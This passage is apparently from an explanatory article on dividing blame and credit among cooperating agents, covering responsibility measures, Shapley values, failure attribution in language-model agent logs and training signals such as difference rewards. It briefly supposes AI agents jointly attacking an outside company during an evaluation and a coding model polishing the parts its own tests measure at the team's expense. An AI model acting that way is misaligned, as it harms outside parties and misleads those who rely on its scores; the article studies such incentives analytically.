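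Judging by hindsight does less harm in training, because the results average out over many similar cases. If five in every hundred approvals lead to a failure that the reviewer could have prevented, a penalty of 1 for each of those five and nothing for the rest averages 0.05 per approval, which equals the degree of blame of a reviewer whose estimates are accurate. Payments can average out in the same way. In an example that Chockler and Halpern analyse, Joe sprays his cornfield, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have stayed well without the spray, so Joe's share of the damage is $100. Joe would pay that in 30% of cases, which again averages $30.

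A single verdict can't rely on an average, and a low degree of blame may not settle it. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out two morally relevant factors, the person's intentions and the alternatives open to them. Courts also have other aims. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

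### Blame that belongs to a group

Individual blame can be close to zero when everyone expects the others to misbehave. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten of them overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes his own restraint would change nothing, and he overfishes too. Each then has almost no individual blame for the fish dying, even though the fishermen caused it together.

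Earlier, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had suggested treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have saved the fish, but they left open how to divide that agent's blame among individuals.

Friedenberg and Halpern answer in two steps. They calculate a group's blameworthiness by comparing what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating:

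group blameworthiness = (fall in the probability of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

The extra cost includes the cost of coordinating, such as lobbying for a catch limit. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much a given cost excuses the group. The group's score is the highest score of any feasible alternative. If a catch limit would cut the chance of losing the fish from 99% to 19%, and the extra cost is a quarter of N, the score for that alternative is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fishermen have no common language and could coordinate only at enormous cost, the score is close to zero.

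They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members, setting v(S) to the blameworthiness of each smaller group S. They justify this rule with Young's theorem, applying its conditions to shares of blame.

They work through a committee of seven in which five members vote no and a bill fails. Members could have put pressure on one another to vote yes, at a cost. The figures depend heavily on what each member believed:

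| Member's vote and beliefs | Blame of the whole committee | Blame of that member |
|---|---|---|
| No; switching would have cost her 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| No; switching would have cost her 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| No; switching would have cost 2,000, and pressure would have worked less well | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| No; switching would have cost 2,000, and colleagues were 40% likely to vote yes, not 60% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
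| Yes; otherwise as in the first row | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The committee has less blame in the third row than in the first, but the member has slightly more, because her own vote matters more when pressure on colleagues is less effective. Each row also uses a different member's beliefs, so adding the individual figures does not give the committee's blame. The shares add up only if someone first chooses one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

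The philosopher David Cooper denied that group blame can always be divided. He compared it to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no specific portion of it is due to the carrots. Friedenberg and Halpern read him as denying that the members' shares must add up to the group's blame. If he is right about a particular case, an investigator can still hold the group to account, but any exact division of its blame is artificial.

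A large group of AI agents could raise the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 agents in a security evaluation can exchange messages, and 700 of them join an attack on an outside company. Those counts do not establish how many agents the attack needed. If the agents were interchangeable and any m of them would have been enough, each participant's degree of responsibility would be 1/(701 − m), which is 1 if the attack needed all 700 agents and 1/601 if it needed only 100.

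Group blameworthiness does not shrink in this way as more agents join. Agents that were already exchanging messages could presumably have agreed to stay out of the attack at little cost, which would make the group's score high. By the same reasoning, the group should include the people who ran the evaluation, to the extent that they could have prevented the break-in at a reasonable cost.

### When one decision changes the next

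In a long project, each decision affects what later contributors see and therefore what they do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this in a general model of teamwork where several agents act over a series of steps, each agent sees only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens next.

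They found that the existing definitions gave strange results when agents react to one another. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. A later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition lets other actions be held fixed only as they actually happened. If the poison stays in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

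The but-for test works poorly for a different assassin, who has two opportunities to poison a glass and uses the second only if the glass is still safe. He poisons it at the first opportunity. The victim would have survived only if both decisions had been different, so the but-for cause includes his decision *not* to poison the glass the second time.

Triantafyllou et al. start from a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the event if they had been different. An action in this set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined course of events. The other actions are contingencies. The second assassin's first decision is therefore the cause, and his second decision is a contingency because he would have seen a safe glass. In the bodyguard example, only the assassin's choice is a cause.

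The second assassin's case also reveals a loophole in the degree of responsibility. His degree is 1/2 because two decisions would have had to change. It would be 1 if he were disposed to give up after one attempt, so the more determined killer gets the lower score. Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by leaving an agent's own contingent actions out of the count, which gives both killers a degree of 1. The same correction would prevent a coding model from reducing its responsibility for a bug by being disposed to write the bug again.

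The paper tested how often the definitions disagree using a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. It analysed 250 games that one team failed to win, with four to eight cards in each hand. Even a five-card game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of causes and circumstances that would have changed the result. In six-card games, each team makes 12 decisions. In at least half of these games, the later Halpern–Pearl definition labelled two or more decisions as causes that the paper's own definition treats as contingencies, and the but-for test mislabelled at least three by the paper's definition. Correcting the labels to match that definition changed the two teammates' degrees of responsibility, each measured from 0 to 1, by a combined maximum of between 0.5 and 1.12, depending on the formula.

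These figures show that the choice of definition can change who looks responsible. They don't show that the researchers' verdicts are right, because they measure disagreement with a standard the researchers proposed themselves. The experiments assumed that the investigator knew every agent's policy and every chance event, and they relied on an exhaustive search. The follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), replaces the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the more promising alternatives.

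Even with faster search, chance can make it impossible to tell whether an agent's choice caused a failure. Suppose that a launch succeeds half the time whichever of two databases C picks. C picked database A, and the launch failed. Perhaps bad luck would have ruined the launch with either database. Or perhaps luck always favours exactly one database, in which case database B would have succeeded. Under both accounts, each database succeeds half the time, so no number of launches can distinguish between them. Triantafyllou and his co-authors acknowledge this problem and choose a class of models that rules out one kind of implausible answer. A trainer can avoid the problem because training needs only the average difference between A and B, but it remains for anyone who wants to know whether C's choice ruined this particular launch.

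### Separating later reactions from changes in the world

An investigator may know how much an action mattered but not why. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's effect into the part that passes through later agents' decisions and the part that passes through changes in the environment.

They begin with the *total counterfactual effect*, the expected outcome if the action had been different in this particular run, minus the actual outcome. Suppose that P chose market A, and C wrote code to suit it. If P had chosen market B, C would have written different code. The four possible results are:

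| | Code written for A | Code written for B |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in market A | 200 (what happened) | 180 |
| Launch in market B | 220 | 300 |

The total effect of choosing market B instead of A is 300 − 200 = 100. To find the part that passes through agents, the method keeps the launch in market A but has C write the code it would have written for B. The result falls from 200 to 180, so this part is −20. Moving the launch to market B with that same code raises the result from 180 to 300, so the environment's part is 120. The two parts add up to the total effect of 100.

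Measuring each part on its own, starting from what actually happened, would miss the combined change of 100. The new code alone lowers earnings by 20 and the new market alone raises them by 20, so the separate effects add up to zero. The market and the code are worth more together, and someone has to decide which part gets the extra gain. The method gives it to the environment. Taking the steps in the opposite order would give 20 to the environment and 80 to the agent. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so neither is the only way to divide the credit.

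One experiment simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the run analysed, the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at the tenth step and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 37 of those 82 percentage points come from the override's effect on the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant, and about 45 from its effect on the patient's condition.

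Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the assistant. They divide the environment's part among the patient's successive states, according to how much knowing the chance events at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the other experiment, a language model instructs two reinforcement-learning agents to complete a series of tasks in a grid world. In one case, as in the market example, the effects, each measured separately from the actual run, did not add up to the total.

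The researchers could calculate these effects because they had a simulator and made an assumption about how chance works that observations cannot confirm. For a real patient, the 82% would be much less certain. The split is probably more useful for diagnosis than for training. If only the clinician's policy is being improved, all 82 points are relevant to the decision at the tenth step, whichever route the effect takes. But a hospital deciding what to fix can use the fact that almost half of the effect depends on how the clinician and the assistant would have reacted afterwards.

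### Can anyone find the culprit in a real record?

When a task fails, developers have a log but rarely a causal model of their agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent responsible from such logs. It used failures from 127 systems of language-model agents that were trying to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web.

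Their definition of a *decisive error* is a form of the but-for test. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with everything before it left unchanged and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive error.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure in 184 cases. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The language models did much worse. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On the one carefully hand-built system in the collection, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

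This is partly because the logs contained what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably identify the culprit from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases. Their new benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three systems, with complete inputs and a copy of each system that investigators can rerun.

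Under the 2026 definition, the failure step is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, the checker gets the blame, because the team could still have recovered until then. Under the 2025 definition, the agent that invented the fact would be to blame, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. In the software team, a recoverable error in P's plan would therefore be P's failure under the 2025 definition, but H's under the 2026 one if catching such errors was her job. A company that wants to prevent such failures has reason both to train P and to ask H what went wrong, so neither label is enough on its own.

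The newer scores are higher:

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log and the task's correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus re-running the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete log without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Complete log and re-running, without the correct answer | 60.6% | 27.6% |

These results don't measure progress since 2025, because the tasks, the definition and the methods all differ. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description from the logs in the 2026 benchmark, accuracy with the correct answer supplied fell to 54% for identifying the agent and 17% for identifying the step. Saving complete inputs therefore made far more difference than re-running the system. They tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so current scores may well be higher.

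A perfect score would mean agreeing with the experts, whose labels are also judgements. Before discussion, the TraceElephant experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. Re-running a system can test a label, but one successful re-run is weak evidence. If a system solves a task in 40% of attempts, correcting a harmless step and re-running the system will appear to fix the failure 40% of the time. An investigator has to repeat the run many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

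That is feasible when a task takes minutes and has a known answer, but not when each result takes six months. The company could still restart C from its saved inputs a hundred times and see how often it writes the same flaw.

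## Can a division add up, be fair and reward improvement?

Suppose the company tells P, C and H how much blame each bears for a poor result, then keeps all three for the next project. It would want an agent that does better next time to bear less blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) calls this *performance monotonicity*. If only one agent changes its behaviour and the team's expected result does not fall, that agent's blame must not rise.

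In their model, the agents share blame for the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both averaged over chance. For each group S of agents, v(S) is the avoidable loss, which is how much the team would have gained if that group had acted as well as possible while everyone else acted as they did.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy performance monotonicity while also adding up, treating interchangeable agents alike and giving no blame to agents whose behaviour makes no difference.

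### How an improvement can increase blame

The proof uses two agents that each act once. The paper only numbers their actions, but we can think of them as doing nothing, applying a quick patch and making a full repair. A full repair by either agent is worth 2, unless the other agent applies a patch, which limits the result to 0.9:

| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 patches | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
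| Agent 1 does nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 patches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 repairs | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both do nothing, the gap is 2. Either agent could have closed it alone, so symmetry gives each a blame of 1.

Now suppose agent 1 applies the patch. The result rises to 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. The result is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2's blame must be zero and agent 1 must bear the whole 1.1. Agent 1's blame has gone up from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's result by 0.9.

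Giving up symmetry would not help. Since patching leaves agent 1 with a blame of 1.1, performance monotonicity requires its blame for doing nothing to be at least 1.1. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. Their blame for both doing nothing would then total at least 2.2, but the gap is only 2. The real conflict is among the other three properties, and familiar rules each give up one of them:

| Rule | Adds up | No blame for the irrelevant | Improvement never raises blame |
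|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the gap | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Here, an agent's leave-one-out blame is the avoidable loss of that agent alone.

With two agents, agent 1's Shapley blame is the average of two amounts: how much it could have improved the result given what agent 2 actually did, and how far the team would still have fallen short if agent 2 had responded perfectly to what agent 1 did. When agent 1 switches to the patch, the first amount falls from 2 to 1.1, but the second rises from 0 to 1.1, because even a perfect partner can't repair anything after a patch. The problem is that an agent's Shapley blame depends partly on how well it would work with an ideal partner, even if its real partner is nothing like that.

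Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. One agent steers across a grid with hazards, sometimes badly, and a second agent can override it for a small penalty. They trained versions of the second agent with correct and incorrect beliefs about how often the first one steers well. The version with the correct belief is the best match for the real driver, and it received the lowest leave-one-out blame. It did not receive the lowest Shapley or Banzhaf blame, which are identical when there are two agents. The formula suggests that Shapley blame favours an agent that overrides too rarely for its actual driver, because overriding a perfect driver would only add penalties.

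### A compromise and its price

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called *average participation*. For every possible group, they split the avoidable loss equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the sum of its shares divided by the number of non-empty groups.

This usually rewards improvement. An agent receives blame only through groups that include it, and the best result such a group could have reached doesn't depend on what the agent actually did. So if the agent improves the actual result, the avoidable loss of each of its groups falls by the same amount. In the repair example, agent 1's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when it applies the patch.

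The guarantee covers only changes that don't affect which agents matter. Suppose a patch limited the result to 0.3 instead of 0.9. Applying it would still be better than doing nothing, but agent 2 would no longer matter and agent 1's blame would rise from 1 to about 1.13.

The larger cost is that the blame no longer adds up to the gap. It adds up to the average avoidable loss over all non-empty groups, which can be far smaller. A second simulation shows how much this matters when agents have to coordinate. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level, and the team succeeds at a step if the agents on the lower level have enough total weight. All four always choose the upper level, so the team always fails. The thresholds are 1, 7, 9 and 10, which take at least one, two, three and four agents to reach. They imply these totals, as a percentage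 of the gap:

| Agents needed | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 125% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 100% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 7% |

Leave-one-out assigns full blame to each agent when any of them could have fixed the problem alone, and no blame to anyone when at least two had to act together. Average participation never assigns more blame than the gap, but it leaves 93% of the failure unassigned when all four agents are needed.

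Whether that is acceptable depends on how the blame will be used. An investigator explaining a failure will probably prefer the Shapley value, but someone using the numbers to influence later behaviour has reason to avoid it. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best.

They also consider investigators who have to estimate how the agents behave. Using an estimate in the Shapley formula typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoids this. This is in the spirit of William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. But this approach reduces the total blame, and they warn that agents who receive too little blame have less reason to improve.

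All of these methods use only results to assign credit and blame. In one of the paper's examples, a driver runs a stop sign and could not have avoided the resulting collision by acting differently. The other driver is traveling below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the collision by speeding. These methods assign more blame to the second driver, although the first one broke the law.

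### Why a share of the output is a weak incentive

Performance monotonicity requires only that an agent not receive more blame when it improves. People usually need a stronger incentive, because improving takes effort and their pay has to make up for it.

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that this is a problem for any team that divides exactly what it produces. Suppose that two workers put in efforts e₁ and e₂, their output is e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs a worker e²/2. Extra effort is worthwhile until its cost per unit reaches 1, which happens at e = 1. The output is then 2, the costs total 1, and the surplus is 1. But if each worker receives half the output, an extra unit of effort earns the worker only half a unit, so each stops at e = 0.5. The loss grows quickly with the size of the team:

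| Team | Effort of each worker | Output | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers, best effort | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two workers, equal shares | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ten workers, best effort | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten workers, equal shares | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With equal shares, ten workers produce no more than two.

Changing the formula for the shares can't solve this. A worker will raise their effort to 1 only if their pay rises by a dollar for each extra dollar of output. For both workers to do so, their combined pay must rise by two dollars for each extra dollar of output, but it can rise by only one if the payments always add up to the output.

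The simplest way to give both workers full incentives is to pay each of them the entire output, which means paying out 4 when the output is 2. The company can recover the excess by charging each worker a fixed fee of 1, which doesn't change what they earn from extra effort. But the payments then match the output only when it is 2. At an output of 1.5, the workers receive a total of 1 after the fees, and someone else has to take the remaining 0.5. At an output of 3, they receive 4, and someone else has to supply the missing 1. One role for an outside owner is to absorb these differences.

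The owner could instead pay nothing unless output reaches 2. Each worker then has a reason to put in full effort if the other does. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither will work.

Adding up does less harm when effort is all or nothing. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) studies an employer who offers each agent a fixed share of the outcome. The smallest share that makes an agent work is the cost of its effort divided by its leave-one-out contribution. In one example, effort costs each of two agents 0.25, and a project worth 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 if one agent works and 0.75 if both do. Each agent adds 0.25 when the other is working, so each needs a 100% share. The employer would have to pay twice the output to get both to work, and does better by offering one agent half and leaving the other idle.

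The same formula applies to the software team if we suppose that P, C and H are all people who can either work or stay idle. Their leave-one-out contributions are 180, 360 and 120. If effort costs each of them 60, they need shares of one third, one sixth and one half, which use up the whole 360. If it costs each of them 80, having all three work is still the best plan, with a surplus of 120, but the required shares total 133%, so no division of the sales revenue can get all of them to work.

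Holmström's problem also depends on nobody being able to see who produced what. If the company could measure e₁ and e₂ separately, it could pay each worker their own part of the output. The payments would add up and both workers would put in full effort.

*Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) examines a related case in which each agent has its own task and the employer can see which agents succeed. The employer has a small budget that it can't use for anything else. The paper proves that every optimal contract gives the entire budget to the agents who succeed, however few they are, so adding up helps the employer in this setting. A fixed payment per success is not optimal because it sometimes leaves money unspent that could have strengthened someone's incentive.

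### When contributors choose what to work on

Contributors may also choose their tasks, and a division of the proceeds can lead them to choose the wrong ones. Suppose either Ann or Bo could write a report worth 100, and a second author would add nothing to it. Ann can only work on the report, but Bo could instead write a memo worth 40. They produce the most, 140, if Ann writes the report and Bo writes the memo. Under the Shapley value, however, Bo would get 50 for joining Ann but only 40 for writing the memo, so he joins her and they produce 100. Leave-one-out credit would give him 0 for joining her and 40 for the memo, so he writes the memo. But if he did join her, both would get 0 and nobody would receive the 100.

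*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies a large class of such games, in which each task has its own value and its own way of dividing that value among those who choose it. Shapley shares add up and guarantee a *pure Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no contributor would want to change alone. Leave-one-out shares need not add up, but they also guarantee an equilibrium. Under them, a contributor who switches tasks changes their own share by exactly as much as they change the total, so the choices that produce the highest total are always an equilibrium.

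Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees an equilibrium in every game of this kind must be a version of the Shapley value, possibly with unequal weights and priorities among the contributors. If the shares must add up to what the team produced, it must be the Shapley value of the real outcome. Otherwise it may be the Shapley value of some other quantity. They cite an earlier result showing that requiring the shares to add up can lead to poor equilibria. For some outcomes with diminishing returns, whatever weights the designer chooses, there is a game in which even the best equilibrium is worth only half as much as the best outcome.

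The guarantee for leave-one-out shares also has a limit, because there may be other, worse equilibria. In Sempere's example of two donors, funding separate projects is an equilibrium under leave-one-out credit, but so is funding the joint project, which produces less. The Shapley value removes the worse equilibrium in this example.

### When contributors can stay away

The Shapley value no longer guarantees an equilibrium when contributors have private costs and the budget is fixed. In *Compensation Design* (2026), Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues consider a platform that pays independent contributors, such as video makers, who decide whether to take part. The platform doesn't know their costs, and it divides a fixed budget among those who take part in proportion to their Shapley values.

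They construct an example with four contributors in which somebody always wants to change their decision. With a budget of 60, the costs of contributors 1 to 4 are 15, 10, 12 and 20. Contributor 3 always gains by taking part, but the others can go round in a circle:

| Taking part | Who changes their mind | Payment for taking part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 joins | 10.38 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 leaves | 14.62 | 15 |
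| 2 and 3 | 4 joins | 20.50 | 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2 leaves | 9.50 | 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 joins | 15.38 | 15 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 4 leaves | 19.62 | 20 |

The last departure leaves contributors 1 and 3, and the cycle starts again. Every other combination is unstable too.

Earlier results don't apply because each payment is now a fraction of a fixed budget. A newcomer can reduce everyone else's payment even while increasing the total value, and this may leave someone with a payment below their cost.

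Anagnostides and colleagues show that leave-one-out payments avoid the problem. Each participant receives the budget multiplied by the fraction of the total value that would be lost without them. An equilibrium always exists if each contributor costs less than the budget and adds less value as more others take part. In the example, contributors 1 and 3 take part and the others stay out. Contributor 2 would receive 7.69 for joining, less than its cost of 10.

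If each cost is a small part of the budget, every such equilibrium achieves at least about half of the best value the platform could have bought if it had known all the costs. No fixed formula that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half.

The practical case against Shapley payments is weaker than the cycle suggests. The contributors in the example gain or lose less than 0.6 by changing their choice, so small switching costs could stop the cycle. If contributors gradually learn from experience which choice has served them better, both payment rules also give the platform the same guarantee of about half, on average over time. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the start-up Parallel already uses estimated Shapley values to set what it pays publishers and other creators when AI agents use their work.

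The case for leave-one-out payments depends on diminishing returns, which the software team doesn't have. Paying P, C and H by this formula would cost 183% of the budget.

### What carries over to training

These difficulties with payment arise because people find effort burdensome and somebody has to fund their pay. Neither is true of a model in training unless the trainer makes it so. The trainer can give P and C each the whole 360 as a training signal without anyone having to fund the total of 720. This is Holmström's solution of giving every worker the entire output, with the baseline in place of the fixed fee.

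If the models have no rewards or penalties other than their shares of the outcome, trainers can ignore Holmström's theorem. Even equal shares do no harm, because a signal of 120 instead of 360 makes each update a third as large but doesn't change its direction.

The problem returns when a trainer subtracts a penalty from each model's reward, such as one for that model's long outputs. Suppose two models face the same numbers as the two workers, with a length penalty of e²/2 for effort e. If each model's reward is the entire output minus its own penalty, training favours an effort of 1. If the reward is half the output minus the full penalty, training favours an effort of 0.5, although whether real models learn to reduce their effort in this way is an empirical question. The trainer can fix this by halving the penalty too.

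A reward for a model's own subtask has a similar effect. Suppose that C can earn a bonus of 40 by polishing the parts of the code that its own tests measure, but this takes time from other work and lowers the team's outcome by 60. If C's signal includes the entire outcome, polishing changes the signal by 40 − 60 = −20, so training discourages it. If C gets only a third of the outcome, the change is 40 − 20 = +20, and training encourages polishing. Leave-one-out credit also discourages it, because the team's result without C stays the same, so C's credit falls by the full 60. C's Shapley value might fall by much less. If the loss occurs only when all three work together, it falls by 20, as an equal share would.

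Performance monotonicity matters in training even without private costs. If a trainer used Shapley blame as a penalty, agent 1 in the repair example would get a larger penalty for patching than for doing nothing. It might still learn to make the full repair, which carries no blame. But for the overriding agent in the grid, the behaviour with the least Shapley blame is not the one that works best with its actual partner. The trainer can avoid this problem by using shared reward or leave-one-out credit instead, since training signals don't have to add up.

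However, performance monotonicity is a weak condition. A rule that never assigns blame to any agent satisfies it but gives agents nothing to learn from. A useful signal has to rise when an agent helps, and a gradient-correct signal must also point in the direction of fastest improvement.

A good signal can't help agents that never try anything new. In the simulation with two levels, all four agents always choose the upper level. When success requires at least two of them to switch to the lower level, no agent can change the result alone, so neither shared reward nor leave-one-out credit gives them a reason to switch. If each agent instead independently tried the lower level 10% of the time, the heaviest agent's choice of that level would raise the team's chance of success from zero to about 11%, and both signals would reward it.

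## Which training signals reward what helps the whole team?

Shared reward divides nothing, because every agent receives the whole outcome as its signal. It is still gradient-correct, and a small case shows why. Suppose P writes either a detailed or a rough plan and C writes either careful or hasty code. They work at the same time, and each picks either option with equal probability:

| | C writes careful code | C writes hasty code |
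|---|---|---|
| P writes a detailed plan | 360 | 300 |
| P writes a rough plan | 240 | 240 |

Careful code leads to 300 on average and hasty code to 270, so C's care is worth 30 to the team. Under shared reward, C's signal has the same averages for each kind of code. P's choice changes C's signal from one project to the next, but it can't favour either kind of code, because P is just as likely to write a detailed plan whichever kind C writes.

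The general argument is short. The team's expected outcome J is the sum, over all combinations of actions, of the outcome G times the probability of that combination. That probability is a product with one factor for each agent, and C's parameters appear only in C's own factor, its policy π. Changing them therefore changes J at the rate

∇J = E[ G · ∇log π(a | h) ]

where E is the average over everything that can happen. The right-hand side is C's average update under shared reward. The argument also covers agents that work in sequence. A reviewing model may react to C's code, but its policy doesn't contain C's parameters, so the average already includes its reactions.

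### Two requirements for an agent's signal

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked what each member of a large group of learning agents should maximise for the group to do well. They set two requirements. First, if one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its training signal must rise when the team's score rises and fall when the score falls. They call a system with this property *factored*. Second, the signal must depend mainly on the agent's own action rather than the other agents' actions, a property they call *learnability*.

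Shared reward gives every agent the team's score, so an agent can raise its own reward only by raising that score. In a large team, however, hundreds of other actions can hide the effect of one agent's choice, which makes it hard for the agent to learn whether that choice helped.

In general, no signal can be perfectly learnable and also always reward what helps the team. Suppose the team's score is x · y, where agent 1 sets x and agent 2 sets y. A perfectly learnable signal for agent 1 would depend only on x. But raising x helps the team when y is positive and hurts it when y is negative, so no signal that depends only on x can be right in both cases.

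Making individual rewards add up to the team's score doesn't secure the first requirement either. In Wolpert and Tumer's example of rush-hour traffic, the team's score is the sum of how well each driver does. Each driver can still gain by joining a busy road and slowing down everyone else.

### Subtracting what a default action would have earned

Their solution is to subtract something from the score that the agent can't change. The *difference reward* for agent i is

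Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by c)

where z is the list of everyone's actions and c is a fixed default action. If agent i switches from action a to action b, the first term changes by G(with b) − G(with a). The second term doesn't change, because it never contained i's action. So Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as the team's score, whatever the default is.

C's signals in the example show this for two different defaults:

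| C's code and P's plan | Shared reward | Default: hasty code | Default: careful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, detailed | 360 | 60 | 0 |
| Careful, rough | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty, detailed | 300 | 0 | −60 |
| Hasty, rough | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average lead of careful over hasty code** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

Both defaults remove most of the variation that comes from P's plan, but a poor default may remove none of it. If the default is to write nothing, for example, the difference reward is C's leave-one-out contribution. The company has nothing to ship without C, so this contribution equals the shared reward in every row.

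The derivation assumes that agent i doesn't influence the second term, which takes some care to ensure when other agents react to agent i. Wolpert and Tumer tested this with leaders who choose between nights and followers who always copy their leader. Suppose a group earns 1 if all its members go on night 1 and 0 if they all go on night 0. The scoring formula also assigns a value, say 3, to a leader going on night 0 while the followers go on night 1, although this never happens. If the leader picks night 1 and the trainer's calculation moves only the leader to night 0, the difference reward is 1 − 3 = −2. Picking night 0 gives 0, so training favours the worse night.

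Their remedy is to reset everything the leader's action affects, including the followers. When they used a program to work out from past attendance which agents moved together, and then reset those agents as well, the groups reached the best possible score.

P and C have the same relationship if C writes its code after P chooses a market. In the earlier example, choosing market B is worth 100 more than choosing A once C's reaction is counted. If the trainer replaces P's choice with the default but keeps the code C actually wrote, P's signal is 120 higher for B than for A when the default is A, but only 20 higher when the default is B. If C writes new code for the default market, the difference is 100 in both cases.

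### Seven nights and 168 agents

To compare training signals, Wolpert and Tumer adapted a problem about a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when full. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. A night with x visitors scores x · e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and the team's score is the sum over the seven nights. The best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh. It scores about 13.2, while spreading the agents evenly scores about 3.1.

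They trained the agents with three different signals. One gave each agent an equal share of the value of the night it attended. Another was shared reward, and the third was the difference reward with staying at home as the default. The differences are clearest for one of the 132 agents in the best arrangement:

| Signal | Stays on the crowded night | Joins a night with six visitors |
|---|---|---|
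| Equal share of the night's value | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Shared reward | 13.24 | 13.22 |
| Difference reward | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Moving lowers the score by about 0.03, but the equal share still favours it because the agent gets a seventh of a valuable night and the other six visitors bear the loss. Shared reward and the difference reward both favour staying, but under shared reward the agent has to notice a drop from 13.24 to 13.22 while 167 others are also trying different nights.

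The results, averaged over 50 runs, match this reasoning. Equal shares gave very poor scores that got worse as the agents learned, even though the shares added up to the team's score every week. Shared reward and the difference reward both led to the best arrangement, but shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a version where only one night had any value, shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward.

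The agents used a very simple learning method, with the same settings for all three signals. Tuning the settings separately for each signal might have narrowed the gap in speed, but it would not have made equal shares work, because they reward the wrong move.

### Comparing an action with the agent's own alternatives

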